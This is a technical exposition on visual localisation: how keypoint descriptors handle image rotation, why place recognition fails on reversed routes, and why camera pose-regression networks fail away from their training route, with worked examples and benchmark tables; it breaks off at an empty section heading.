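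Learned descriptors train almost exclusively on upright images, in which roofs sit above windows (Lee, 2026, *Pair-Relative Partial Equivariance for Rotation-Robust Keypoint Descriptor Matching*). A network could learn rotated copies of its filters, so that a quarter turn would only change which filter responds, but these images give it little reason to. Transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many recent systems, have no built-in rotation equivariance either. *REDI-Match* (Ge, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports severe distortions in DINOv3's features when its input is rotated.

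### Invariant and equivariant descriptors

SIFT, a hand-designed method, describes each patch relative to a direction it measures from the patch itself. To find that direction, it sorts the brightness changes around the keypoint by direction into 36 bins of 10 degrees, giving stronger changes more weight, and picks the fullest bin.

A four-number descriptor can show the effect. Suppose the numbers give the strength of the brightness changes pointing right, up, left and down, and that a patch has the descriptor (5, 1, 0, 2). After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the descriptor becomes (2, 5, 1, 0). The cosine similarity between the two is 15/30, or 0.5, although they describe the same patch. A SIFT-style rule that starts reading at the largest number gives (5, 1, 0, 2) before and after the turn.

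A descriptor f is invariant to rotation if f(turned image) = f(image). It is equivariant if f(turned image) = ρ f(image), where ρ is a transformation that depends on the angle but not on the image. In the example, ρ shifts each number by one place. Invariance is the special case in which ρ changes nothing.

The rule that starts at the largest number also gives the same result for two different patches if one has the other's pattern turned sideways, so invariance makes some patches harder to tell apart. Many systems for upright images therefore use Upright SIFT, which skips the direction step. Upright SIFT is still equivariant to quarter turns, because a quarter turn rearranges its 128 numbers in a fixed way.

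### Four remedies

Rotation augmentation changes only the training images. The training program rotates each image of a pair by a random angle and still requires corresponding points to have similar descriptors, which pushes the descriptor towards rotation invariance. When Bökman and colleagues trained DeDoDe this way, it scored 48% on upright pairs and 47% on rotated ones, compared with 49% and 12% before.

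Group-equivariant networks build the symmetry into their layers. Cohen and Welling's first layer applies each filter in all four orientations and keeps the four response maps. When the image makes a quarter turn, each map turns with it and moves to the next place in the cycle, so no response is lost. Later layers process the four maps together and preserve this pattern. Taking the largest of the four responses at each point makes the result invariant.

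The guarantee covers only quarter turns, and downsampling can break it by keeping different pixels after the image is turned. If a layer keeps every second pixel in a row of eight, it keeps pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7, but after a half turn it keeps the original pixels 8, 6, 4 and 2. In a row of nine, it keeps the same five pixels either way. When Ge and colleagues removed the requirement that downsampling keep the same pixels after a turn, their network's AUC@5° on rotated MegaDepth pairs fell from 59% to 21%.

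A steerer is a matrix that serves as ρ for a learned descriptor. DeDoDe's descriptors have 256 numbers, so the steerer for a quarter turn is a 256 × 256 matrix, and applying it four times should give back the original descriptor. For arbitrary angles, the matrices must satisfy ρ(α + β) = ρ(α)ρ(β).

Bökman and colleagues argue that a network trained on upright images can still have a steerer. Small details such as corners occur in all orientations even in upright photographs, so the similarity between two patches should stay roughly the same when both turn by the same angle. If the similarities stay exactly the same for all patches, turning changes none of the angles between descriptors, and there must be a linear map from the original descriptors to the turned ones. In practice the fit is approximate. A steerer fitted to the unchanged DeDoDe descriptor raised the score on turned pairs from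 12% to 43%. Training the descriptor and steerer together gave 50% on turned pairs and 51% on upright ones, where the original DeDoDe scored slightly lower.

A steerer doesn't give the angle between two images, so the system still has to try several angles and keep the best. But it can do this with one run of the network and a few matrix multiplications, instead of running the network again for each rotation of the image, which takes eight runs at steps of 45 degrees.

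Keeping the best of several tries also makes a wrong match more likely. If a wrong pair of images passes the threshold 1% of the time on one try, it passes 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of the time with four independent tries and 7.7% with eight. Real tries aren't independent, because they compare the same two images, so the figure for four tries lies somewhere between 1% and 4%.

A higher threshold can undo this, but then the system misses more correct matches. In the earlier invented example of the street by day, a threshold of 0.686 lets through 1% of the wrong images and misses 1.1% of the correct matches. To keep the total at 1% over four independent tries, each try can let through only 0.25% of the wrong images. The threshold then has to rise to 0.724, and the system misses about 6.5% of the correct matches.

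Most rotation tests contain only image pairs that show the same scene, so they can't measure how often trying extra angles lets wrong pairs through. AIMS, which pairs photographs taken by astronauts on the International Space Station with satellite images, also includes wrong pairs. One of Bökman and colleagues' steerers, which tried eight angles for every pair of points, reached an average precision of 58% on AIMS, compared with 52% for SE2-LoFTR, a matcher built on a rotation-equivariant network. So the extra tries didn't cancel the benefit on AIMS, although the comparison doesn't show how many wrong pairs they let through.

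### In the descriptor or in the matcher

Many current systems pair descriptors with a learned matcher such as LightGlue instead of by plain similarity. LightGlue is a network that takes the keypoints and descriptors of both images and refines the descriptors over several layers before pairing them. This raises the question of whether the matcher or the network that produces the descriptors should learn to handle rotation.

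Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Who Handles Orientation?*, trained three versions of one system on seventeen datasets. One had no rotation augmentation, one had it only for the matcher, and one had it for both the descriptor and the matcher. They did not train a version with augmentation only for the descriptor, because the matcher, LightGlue, also receives the keypoints' image coordinates, so the system would still be sensitive to rotation. The training rotations were multiples of 90 degrees. The table gives AUC@20° for outdoor pairs from MegaDepth and indoor pairs from ScanNet, with an older system for comparison.

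| System | MegaDepth, upright | MegaDepth, turned | ScanNet, upright | ScanNet, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint with LightGlue | 76.4% | 23.9% | 48.9% | 12.3% |
| No augmentation | 83.6% | 81.2% | 68.7% | 44.3% |
| Matcher only | 83.4% | 82.9% | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| Descriptor and matcher | 83.2% | 82.8% | 68.4% | 68.0% |

The tests with rotated images rotate each image of a pair independently, so in about a quarter of the pairs both images turn by the same amount. If those pairs score as well as upright ones, the older system gets only about 6% on the MegaDepth pairs whose rotations differ. Under the same assumption, the version without augmentation gets about 80% on such pairs outdoors but about 36% indoors.

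Where the augmentation was applied made almost no difference to accuracy, but it did affect speed. With an invariant descriptor, the early layers of the matcher already handle rotation, so the system can stop after fewer layers.

Nordström and colleagues also used three harder tests. WxBS has 37 pairs with extreme changes of sensor, viewpoint and light, and HardMatch has 1,000 pairs in 100 categories. SatAst comes from *RoMa v2* (2025), which presents a matcher that pairs whole images pixel by pixel. It has 39 pairs of astronaut and satellite images, plus copies with the satellite image rotated, for a total of 156 pairs. All three tests measure how closely the result agrees with hand-marked points, to within 10 pixels.

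| Augmentation | WxBS, upright | WxBS, turned | HardMatch, upright | HardMatch, turned | SatAst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 39.2% | 18.8% |
| Matcher only | 71.2% | 62.8% | 51.1% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| Descriptor and matcher | 65.5% | 62.7% | 50.8% | 50.6% | 47.7% |

Augmentation at this scale barely hurts upright performance. Nordström and colleagues conclude that it doesn't hurt, but it lowered the score on upright MegaDepth pairs by 0.2 to 0.4 points, slightly more than the variation of about 0.1 from RANSAC's random draws. The small gains on upright HardMatch come from pictures of stars and planets, which have no natural upright orientation. Nordström and colleagues also write that both rotation-trained versions beat the baseline on upright WxBS, but in their figures only the version with augmentation in the matcher does, while the other scores 3.2 points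 below the baseline. WxBS has only 37 pairs, so neither difference means much.

The training data had a larger effect than any of this. Without rotation augmentation, a system trained only on MegaDepth scored 82.0% on upright MegaDepth pairs and 29.1% on turned ones. The same design trained on all seventeen datasets, also without augmentation, scored 83.2% and 81.0%. Nordström and colleagues attribute this partly to the aerial images in the larger collection, which show the ground at many angles. The comparison changes the kind of images as well as their number, so it doesn't show that more street photographs would have helped. The system trained on all seventeen datasets still loses 24 points on turned indoor pairs, does poorly on SatAst, and gets worse as the angle approaches 180 degrees.

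### The case against augmentation

Ge and colleagues reject both augmentation and steerers because, they argue, these methods degrade the directional information in the features and so perform poorly when an extreme rotation is combined with a large change of viewpoint. Strictly equivariant networks keep that information but must be trained from scratch, so they can't directly reuse a large pre-trained network such as DINOv3.

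One solution is to train a small group-equivariant network, with about 2.7 million weights, to reproduce the features of the DINOv3 model, which has about 303 million. To match two images, the system rotates the features of one by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. For each rotation, it computes the probability that each point matches each point in the other image. These probabilities should be most concentrated at the correct rotation. The system measures this by entropy, scaled so that an even spread scores 1. For a point with four possible matches, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 0.12. The system picks the rotation with the lowest average entropy, undoes it, and matches the images as if both were upright. Because it picks the best of four rotations, a wrong pair of images also has four chances to get a low score, though only in this first step.

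The table shows results from Ge and colleagues' own runs, with AUC@20° for the first four columns and the 10-unit limit for SatAst.

| System | MegaDepth, upright | MegaDepth, turned | ScanNet, upright | ScanNet, turned | SatAst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDI-Match | 84.9% | 84.8% | 68.8% | 68.0% | 50.6% |
| RoMa v2 | 85.2% | 80.1% | 73.4% | 65.9% | 24.2% |
| Steerers | 80.2% | 78.9% | 44.6% | 44.5% | 2.9% |
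| Nordström and colleagues' system | 79.8% | 76.6% | 66.6% | 45.4% | 42.0% |

REDI-Match loses almost no accuracy when the images are rotated. The results for steerers give less support to the argument against them. MegaDepth and ScanNet pairs already differ in viewpoint, and adding a rotation lowered steerers' scores by only 1.3 points on one and 0.1 on the other. Steerers do perform very poorly on SatAst, but SatAst combines rotation with large changes of scale and with satellite images unlike anything in the training data. Ge and colleagues don't score the unrotated pairs separately, so the poor result can't be attributed to rotation. Steerers also handled astronaut photographs on AIMS, where the task was to recognise the right satellite image rather than to align it precisely.

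Ge and colleagues found that Nordström and colleagues' rotation-trained system loses 21 points when the ScanNet pairs are rotated. In Nordström and colleagues' own tests, the versions trained with rotation augmentation lost at most 1 point, while the version without it lost 24. Ge and colleagues resized all images to 576 × 576 pixels, which probably explains part of the gap. If they rotated the images before resizing them, making them square would also have distorted the two images of a pair in different directions. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the ScanNet result is weak evidence against augmentation.

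SatAst scores also vary between papers. *RoMa v2* reports 37.0% for its own matcher, but Ge and colleagues measured it at 24.2%. Ge and colleagues label the SatAst limits in degrees, whereas the test's designers used pixels. REDI-Match's 50.6% is therefore not directly comparable with the 47.7% that Nordström and colleagues report for the best version of their system. In Ge and colleagues' runs, REDI-Match scores about 9 percentage points higher than that system.

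REDI-Match also uses some augmentation. Its small network was trained to reproduce DINOv3's features with rotated images in the training data. Training with upright images only lowered the SatAst score by less than a point, to 50.0%, so the method's robustness to rotation comes mostly from its equivariant design.

### How much rotation to prepare for

A delivery robot's camera stays within a few degrees of upright. A phone can measure the direction of gravity and rotate its images upright before matching. This correction doesn't work for a camera that points straight down, because gravity then runs along the viewing axis and gives no upright direction in the image.

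Lee therefore measures equivariance against the rotations that occur between the images of a pair. He calls a descriptor partially equivariant if ‖f(image turned by θ) − ρ(θ) f(image)‖², averaged over images and the angles θ typical of the application, stays below some small ε. To show that the mix of angles matters, he tested the same unchanged DeDoDe descriptor on MegaDepth pairs turned first by angles typical of handheld cameras and then by angles spread evenly over the full circle.

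| Steering | Handheld angles, AUC@5° | All angles equally likely, AUC@5° |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 10.7% |
| Exact steerer | 50.7% | 19.7% |
| Free-form steerer | 49.9% | 35.0% |

For handheld images, steering is useless or slightly harmful. For images at arbitrary angles, the free-form steerer more than triples the score.

The free-form steerer drops the rule ρ(α + β) = ρ(α)ρ(β), under which the matrix for a half turn must be the square of the matrix for a quarter turn. Lee proves that the best matrices for a given descriptor obey this rule only under a restrictive condition, which descriptors trained on upright images generally violate. For a half turn, the exact steerer's descriptors had an average error of 0.45, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity to the true descriptors. The free-form steerer's error was 0.25, close to the 0.24 of the best possible matrix for that angle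 alone.

The free-form steerer's advantage depends on leaving the descriptor unchanged. When Lee trained the descriptor and steerer together, the exact version scored 47.0% on quarter turns and the free-form version 47.1%. With a larger descriptor, the exact version scored 46.1% and the free-form version 41.5%. A free-form steerer is thus mainly useful for adding rotation robustness to a descriptor that can't be retrained. Lee tested only DeDoDe descriptors, paired by similarity rather than by a learned matcher, so we can't tell from his results whether Nordström and colleagues' system would benefit too.

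## Why is a known place missed from another direction?

Unlike in-plane rotation, a change of heading moves part of the scene out of the picture. For a camera that turns on the spot, the loss is easy to calculate. If the field of view is F degrees wide and the camera turns by Δ degrees, the two pictures share

1 − Δ/F

of the view, or nothing once Δ reaches F. With a 60° field of view, a 45° turn leaves a quarter of the view shared and a 60° turn leaves none. After that, no descriptor can match what is not in view. If two such pictures still score highly, it is because the whole street has similar brickwork, and the next street may score just as well.

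Two 60° views taken from the same spot at random headings overlap only a third of the time, and they overlap by half or more a sixth of the time.

A camera that moves sideways without turning loses sight of nearby things first. A 60° view is 11.5 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, so a 5-metre step to the side keeps 57% of what was visible at that distance. At 50 metres, the same step keeps 91%. Turning as well as moving can bring lost things back into view. For example, someone who crosses the street and turns round may see the same shopfront from its other end.

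### The same street, driven back

Suppose a car films the road ahead while driving along a street, and does the same on the way back. Two images taken at the same spot show nothing in common, because the camera faced opposite ways. An image taken further up the street on the return trip does show some of what the camera saw ahead of it on the first trip. If the houses stand 10 metres to the side of the camera's path, a camera with a 60° field of view sees the house fronts only from about 17 metres ahead. Two images therefore show the same stretch of wall only if they were taken facing each other from at least 35 metres apart. At 60 metres apart, they share about 25 metres of wall, but the end that is nearer in one image is farther away in the other, and the wall moves from the left of the picture to the right.

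Garg, Suenderhauf and Milford (2018), in *LoST?*, measured this offset in Oxford by comparing pictures from a car's rear camera with those from its front camera. On average, the descriptors were most alike when the cameras were about 40 metres apart. They think this is somewhat too high, because the calculation assumes every picture has a correct match. When they checked a handful of pairs by eye, the offset was about 30 metres. The offset also depends on the landmark. For example, a building 20 metres long matches best when the cameras are at its two ends, 20 metres apart.

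A match usually counts as correct only if the two pictures were taken within 25 metres of each other. Under this rule, matching two pictures of the same house front taken 35 metres apart would be a false positive. Garg and colleagues widened the radius to 80 metres for their main test, which allows such matches to count as correct. However, on a 2-kilometre route, the wider radius would also raise the chance of a random guess being correct from 2.5% to about 8%.

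Their remedy, LoST, uses a semantic descriptor, which is based on what the picture shows. A segmentation network labels each part of the image, and LoST summarises the features of road, buildings and vegetation separately, so that buildings are compared with buildings. For the ten best candidates, it then mirrors one picture left to right and checks whether matching details line up horizontally. In the Oxford tests, with image sequences covering 100 metres, LoST had more than twice the recall of the other methods at 100% precision. When the rear pictures were taken by day and the front pictures at night, the other methods never reached 100% precision.

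The mirroring only makes sense if the system already assumes that the route is reversed. LoST also performs poorly at corners, where each camera faces a street outside the other's view. In a forest, where nearly everything is labelled "vegetation", the categories would presumably help very little.

### Forest trails in both directions

The largest recent test of reversed routes comes from the two Australian forests where Matheson and colleagues studied retrieval failures. *WildCross* (Knights, Reid and colleagues, 2026) describes eight recordings along 33 kilometres of trail, with 476,000 images from a single forward-facing camera. In each forest, recording 2 follows the route of recording 1 backwards, recording 3 takes a longer route, and recording 4 repeats recording 1 after 14 months. The 25-metre rule determines which matches are correct.

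Knights and colleagues tested four descriptors with their published weights. They then fine-tuned each one on three recordings per forest, holding out the fourth, and tested it again. BoQ did best overall after fine-tuning. Its Recall@1 was as follows.

| Test | Published weights | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Revisits within one recording, average | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| Karawatha, recording 2 | 45.1% | 90.8% |
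| Karawatha, recording 3 | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Venman, recording 3 | 11.6% | 28.7% |
| Map from the other recordings, average | 53.8% | 61.9% |

On established urban benchmarks, BoQ exceeds 90%. (The text of the WildCross paper gives 64.45% and 61.44% for the two fine-tuned averages. Its tables give 63.17% and 61.87%, and so do Hall, Knights and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Benchmarking for Robotic Perception in Natural Environments*.)

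Recording 3 revisits the most places in the opposite direction, and in both forests it scores far below the other recordings. When the queries and map come from different recordings, Recall@1 drops substantially whenever the reversed recording is used for either. Hall and colleagues note that images of the same location then overlap little or not at all.

The forest explains part of the gap to the urban figures, since MegaLoc scored well below its Oxford results even on the forest recordings that weren't reversed. But fine-tuning raised BoQ to 91% on one Karawatha recording and left it at 29% on Venman's recording 3, so learning what a forest looks like isn't enough to close the gap. The fine-tuning also didn't train the networks to match opposite views, because it treated two images as the same place only if they were within 5 metres and 15 degrees of each other. The test has no limit on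 heading.

Laser scans of the same trails are a useful comparison because each piece of the laser map covers everything within 30 metres in all directions. Reversing the route rotates the piece but doesn't replace its content. The best laser method reached 84.9% between recordings, even though its matches had to be within 3 metres. But all three laser methods scored only about 57% on Karawatha's recording 3, so that trail is probably also hard for reasons other than viewing direction.

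### Adding estimated depth

Leaves and light change more readily than the layout of trunks and path. *Geometry-Conditioned Visual Place Recognition in Natural Environments* (Nedov, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds depth to SALAD, a place descriptor built on the vision network DINOv2, without using a depth sensor. Instead, the network Depth Anything V2 uses a single image to estimate the depth of every pixel. A small second network converts this depth map into features of the same form as SALAD's image features and adds the two together. Each feature channel has its own learned weight for the depth part, which starts at 0.01 so that the descriptor is almost unchanged at first.

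Nedov and colleagues call the method depth-aware distillation. Training has two stages. In the first, SALAD stays fixed, and the program learns only the depth features and their weights, with a penalty for moving the descriptor away from the original. In the second, the program drops the penalty and also adjusts the last layers of SALAD.

When queries were matched against a different recording, it raised average Recall@1 from 61.41% to 66.37%. Several of the largest gains involved the reversed recording, including 13.1 points for Karawatha queries from 14 months later matched against the reversed map. Within Venman's recording 3, Recall@1 rose from 23.3% to 36.5%, but within Karawatha's recordings 3 and 4 it fell by less than a point.

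It is less clear how much of the gain comes from depth. Nedov and colleagues call their baseline matched, but its scores are identical to those that Knights and colleagues published for SALAD, so it may not have been trained in the same way as the new method. The new training mirrors each image left to right with 50% probability, independently of the images it is paired with. That alone could teach a descriptor to tolerate the swapped sides of a reversed view, much as LoST's mirroring does. But a version that trained all the parts at once scored 59.84%, below the baseline. If that version used the same mirroring, mirroring alone doesn't explain the gain.

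Depth can't restore overlap either, because the depth map covers only what the camera sees. A third of the top-ranked matches between recordings are still wrong.

### Turning a reversal into a rotation

Two cars travelling in opposite directions both see the road surface at close range. From a driver's height, perspective stretches and shrinks the image of a crack differently in each direction. From directly above, the two images would differ only by an in-plane rotation of 180 degrees.

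*RoRD* (Parihar, Gujarathi and colleagues, 2021) converts images to top-down views, then matches them using descriptors trained on randomly rotated images. For a flat surface, a single 3 × 3 matrix (a homography) moves every pixel to where it would appear from above. A car's camera has a fixed height and tilt, so one matrix works for all its images.

A test in Oxford used 835 front-camera images as queries. Satellite positioning first limited the candidates to rear-camera images within 52 metres, and a match counted as correct if it was within 7 metres.

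| Method | Recall |
|---|---|
| RoRD, from above | 70.3% |
| SIFT, from above | 35.0% |
| SuperPoint with the learned matcher SuperGlue, from above | 25.5% |
| D2-Net, from above | 22.2% |
| LoST, ordinary view | 10.3% |

If the rear images are evenly spaced, picking one at random from the 104-metre stretch would be right about 13% of the time, so LoST does no better than guessing here. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Parihar and colleagues included LoST for completeness and it works at larger distances. D2-Net's low score is more informative. It was given the same top-down views but couldn't use them because it wasn't trained for rotation.

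The same pattern appeared when Parihar and colleagues filmed a tabletop from all sides and estimated relative poses. The overhead view cut RoRD's average rotation error from 62° to 9°, but left D2-Net's at about 80°.

RoRD's place-recognition figure depends on a rough starting position, a camera with fixed geometry, and a road with visible cracks or patches. Traffic, snow or fresh asphalt would presumably hide the cracks and patches. For surfaces other than the road, the system must first find the plane. The plane detectors that the researchers tried mostly failed on their own recordings, so they marked the planes by hand.

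*Single-Image Depth Prediction Makes Feature Matching Easier* (Toft, Turmukhambetov and colleagues, 2020) also finds the planes automatically, using estimated depth. It computes the direction each small patch of surface faces, groups these directions into three perpendicular ones, and warps each flat region as if the camera faced it squarely. A wall seen at 30 degrees to its surface appears at about half its proper width, and the warp corrects this. The method discards parts of a wall seen at less than 10 degrees to the surface, because the warp would stretch them too much. It leaves everything that isn't flat unchanged.

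In tests of reversed driving in Oxford, the researchers needed to warp only the ground. They matched 1,446 rear-camera queries against all 3,873 front-camera images, without first narrowing the search by position, and found the right place far more often than with unwarped images. They had to check the matches by eye because cameras that see the same ground can be several metres apart. The queries came from the same drive as the map or from one about ten minutes later, so the light hardly changed.

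Rectification needs flat surfaces that fill enough of the picture, and pedestrians, parked cars or bushes can hide them. The uncertainty of the estimated depth grows with the square of the distance, so it is about nine times as large at 30 metres as at 10. This makes distant planes unreliable. The depth network was also trained only on upright images and fails on rotated ones.

### Storing more of the circle

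One can record a wider view instead of working harder on a narrow one. A panorama covers every heading, so reversing the direction of travel only shifts the image sideways by half its width. Garg and colleagues describe panoramic cameras and laser scanners as the usual engineering solution. The four cameras on Coco's delivery robots do much the same job. However, panoramas need special equipment, take more memory, can have visible errors where the images join, and don't fit descriptors made for ordinary pictures (Ismagilov, Majeed and colleagues, 2025, *Joint Multi-Condition Representation Modeling via Matrix Factorization for Visual Place Recognition*).

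Their alternative is to store ordinary images of each place at several headings. The overlap formula gives the number needed. A query overlaps least with its nearest stored image when it is halfway between two stored headings, so to guarantee that some stored image shares at least a fraction s of the view, the headings can be at most 2F(1 − s) apart. Sharing at least half the view therefore takes six headings per place with a 60° camera and four with a 90° camera.

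The simplest way to use such a map is to compare the query with each image separately and keep the highest similarity. Ismagilov and colleagues instead compare the query with the small subspace spanned by a place's descriptors. They compute perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, make them the columns of a matrix Q, and score the place by the length of Qᵀd, where d is the query's unit-length descriptor. The score is high if some mixture of the stored descriptors comes close to d.

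If a query lies between two stored headings whose descriptors are perpendicular, and its similarity to each is 0.6, the combined score is √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85. A wrong place with only one similar image, at 0.7, would win if only the best image counted, but it loses under the combined score. If that place has a second image at 0.5, perpendicular to the first, its combined score is 0.86 and it wins again. The combined score is never lower than the best single similarity, so the scores of wrong places can rise too, and a threshold chosen for single images would accept more of them.

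To test this, Ismagilov and colleagues assembled street images of 1,849 places in Southampton, each with four 90° views at right angles to one another. The difficult queries point between the stored headings but still share between half and two thirds of their view with the nearest stored image. The method's largest gains, about 18 points of Recall@1 over the best single map, came from combining different seasons and weather. For changes of viewpoint, they say the benefit depends on how well the stored images cover the queries. A street recorded in only one direction has no images from the other direction to combine.

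### Heading from the air

A drone's localisation system can also miss a known place, even when satellite images cover every street, because those images show roofs from above, while a camera tilted towards the horizon also captures walls. Retrieving the most similar satellite tile also does not give the drone's heading.

*SatFix* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates a drone's position and heading directly. Its network, built on the feed-forward 3D model VGGT-Ω, divides the satellite image into a grid and compares each cell's features with those of the drone image. From this comparison, it predicts the probability that each cell contains the drone and a small correction to the position within the cell. The most probable cell determines the position, and the same probabilities determine how much each part of the map counts towards the heading. The network outputs the heading as its cosine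 and sine because an angle in degrees would jump from 359 to 0 at north.

The test used 839 locations that were not in the training data, each with a satellite image about 630 metres on a side.

| | One view | Nine views |
|---|---|---|
| Median position error | 45.66 m | 21.96 m |
| Median heading error | 20.81° | 8.73° |

The median heading error from a single view is 20.81°, compared with 90° for random guessing, so one view contains a good deal of information about direction. But an error of 20.81° is about a third of a 60° field of view and misplaces an object 100 metres away by about 36 metres. An error of 8.73° misplaces it by about 15 metres. Extra views don't help by themselves, since a fine-tuned VGGT-Ω without the map-matching parts still had a median heading error of 25.43° with nine views.

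With one view, SatFix put 52% of the images within 50 metres of their true position and 17% within 10 metres. These figures come from favourable conditions. Zeng and colleagues used drone views rendered from Google Earth, so the test excluded the effects of real weather, camera blur and recent building work. They also assumed that the drone is inside the satellite image it receives, so the median errors don't show what pose the network would return for a drone outside it.

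## Why do pose-regression networks fail away from their training route?

A pose-regression network receives only the query, because training has stored the map in its weights, whereas SatFix receives a satellite image as its map with each query. Pose regression began with PoseNet, which Alex Kendall, Matthew Grimes and Roberto Cipolla presented in 2015. They trained a convolutional network on photographs of one scene with known poses, minimising a weighted combination of position and orientation errors.

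PoseNet's median position errors were between 1.5 and 2.7 metres at four sites in Cambridge. Later versions were more accurate but kept the same structure. Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019) analysed how that structure affects pose estimates for cameras that leave the training route in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*.

### A sum of base positions

Sattler and colleagues divide the network into three stages. The first extracts features from the image. The second turns these features into a list of n numbers, α₁ to αₙ. The third is the last layer, which is linear: it multiplies each number by a fixed vector, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset. The predicted position is therefore

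ĉ = c₀ + α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ.

Training sets the offset c₀ and the vectors c₁ to cₙ. After that, only the weights α change from image to image. Sattler and colleagues call c₁ to cₙ base translations. In the networks they examined, these vectors are short, and the network computes a position by adding up many of them. The orientation is a sum of the same form, with its own offset and base vectors.

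### One straight street

Suppose a car records all the training images on a street that runs due east, 5 metres north of the origin. If positions are given in metres east and north, every training position has the form (x, 5). A network with the offset (0, 5) and the base vectors (10, 0) and (4, 0) can fit all of these positions. For example, the weights 5 and 1 give (54, 5).

A side street branches off to the north at 54 metres east. Somebody takes a photograph 20 metres up it, at (54, 25). The prediction lies at 5 metres north whatever weights the network computes, because neither base vector has a northward part. The closest possible prediction is the junction, which is 20 metres off. The error may well be larger, since the network did not learn from its training images which weights to compute for a picture of the side street.

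Orientation can fail in the same way. If the car always faced east, the network can fit the training data perfectly with an offset of "east" and base vectors of zero. Its orientation for a camera looking up the side street would then be wrong by 90 degrees.

Adding a northward base vector would not be enough to fix this. Suppose the network also has the vector (0, 10) and still fits the training data perfectly by giving it a weight of 0 for every image from the main street. For the photograph from the side street, a weight of 2 would give the right answer, 0 would put the camera back on the main street, and 50 would put it half a kilometre away. Fitting the training data does not favour any of these weights over the others.

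(Sattler and colleagues place the base translations themselves on the street's line and argue that any linear combination of points on a line stays on it. That holds only if the line passes through the origin or the weights add up to 1. Putting the offset on the line and the base vectors parallel to it, as here, repairs the argument.)

Point matching can localise the same photograph if it shows enough of a mapped object, such as the corner building. The solver can calculate how a 3D point projects into a camera at any position, including positions where no camera has been.

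Training on a longer route does not necessarily help. If the car had also driven along a north-south avenue a kilometre away, the network would need northward base vectors, but it could still give them zero weight for images from the first street. Sattler and colleagues therefore state a stricter condition, that the test positions in each part of the scene must be expressible using the base vectors active there. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the network must also compute the right weights.

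### What happened on the escalator

To test the argument, Sattler and colleagues compared PoseNet and a later regression network, MapNet, with Active Search, which matches hand-designed features to 3D points. In one scene, they trained on images filmed while riding up an escalator and tested on images filmed while riding down the parallel one, with the camera still facing up. In a second scene, they trained on a walk along some building façades and tested from slightly farther away.

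Most of MapNet's base translations lay along a line, as in the street example, and its predictions for the test images fell on or near that line. PoseNet's base translations were more scattered, but its predictions also fell on a line through the training images. MapNet's failure fits the case with no sideways vectors, and PoseNet's fits the case where the vectors exist but get the wrong weights. Active Search worked in both scenes.

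In another scene, the training images were taken along several parallel lines. Both networks predicted positions close to these lines but did not interpolate properly between them. The results are trajectory plots without error values, so they show this pattern clearly but not how large the errors are in metres.

### Is it just image retrieval?

The formula also allows a comparison with image retrieval. If a query's weights differ from those of a training image by Δ₁ to Δₙ, its predicted position is the prediction for that training image plus Δ₁c₁ + … + Δₙcₙ. Retrieval uses the position of the most similar training image without adding an offset. Sattler and colleagues conclude that regression is more closely related to retrieval than to point matching. However, the equation holds for any two images, so experiments are needed to show that the network looks up the nearest one.

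The baseline was DenseVLAD, a hand-designed descriptor. The simple version copies the pose of the most similar training image. The interpolated version takes the 20 or so most similar training images and finds the weights, summing to 1, that bring the weighted sum of their descriptors closest to the query's descriptor. It then combines their poses using the same weights.

No single-image regression method consistently beat this retrieval baseline. In a building with large blank walls, interpolated retrieval had a median error of 0.49 metres, compared with 1.31 metres for the best regression network. On a 1.1-kilometre drive through Oxford, improved versions of MapNet beat simple retrieval, but on a 9.6-kilometre drive they did much worse.

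Some of the comparisons were close, though. At the four Cambridge sites, a 2017 version of PoseNet beat interpolated retrieval on seven of the eight median errors. On a fifth, larger scene, its median error was 20.7 metres, compared with 5.2 metres for simple retrieval.

Sattler and colleagues also tested whether more data would help. They built a 3D model of a Cambridge shop front and rendered extra training images on a grid around the original route. The table shows median errors for the original 203 positions and for the largest set, which had views every 25 centimetres up to 3 metres from the route.

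| Method | 203 training images | 9,412 training images |
|---|---|---|
| PoseNet | 1.19 m, 6.9° | 0.68 m, 5.4° |
| MapNet | 1.07 m, 4.7° | 0.33 m, 1.5° |
| Simple retrieval | 0.98 m, 7.9° | 0.51 m, 6.9° |
| Interpolated retrieval | 0.89 m, 5.7° | 0.38 m, 6.4° |
| Active Search | 0.01 m, 0.04° | not tested |

With 46 times as many images, MapNet's position error fell to a third of its previous value, but it was still much larger than Active Search's. The rendered images make Active Search look more accurate than it would otherwise, because the queries and the map share exactly the same texture and light. On real photographs of the same shop, Active Search's error was 12 centimetres.

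MapNet's orientation error is evidence that it does more than retrieval. Each extra view had the same orientation as the nearest original image, so adding these views could do little to improve retrieval's orientation estimates. With the largest set, both versions of retrieval had orientation errors above 6 degrees, while MapNet's had fallen to 1.5 degrees. MapNet must have learned something about how the image changes as the camera turns.

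### A tendency, not an impossibility

Sattler and colleagues say explicitly that the straight-line solution is only one way to fit the training data, and that with the right network, training objective and enough data, regression should be able to give accurate poses from new viewpoints. Their argument explains why a perfect fit to the training route is no evidence about the side street, but it doesn't prove that every regression network must fail there. The survey *Video Understanding* (2026) similarly says that absolute pose regression may behave like retrieval unless it has dense viewpoint coverage or strong prior knowledge of the scene.

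### Why nobody notices

The network computes weights for any image, and the formula turns any weights into a position. In the street example, the network places the side-street photograph on the main street, with nothing to mark the position as unreliable. The position is also plausible, because it lies on a road inside the map.

Active Search also fails when the query shares too little with the training images, because it finds too few matches. A system can count those matches and return no pose, which is a false negative. Basic pose regression has no matches to count, so it returns a wrong pose for the same photograph, which is a false positive. Some versions estimate their own uncertainty, but those estimates may or may not rise in the side street.

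### Rendering the missing views

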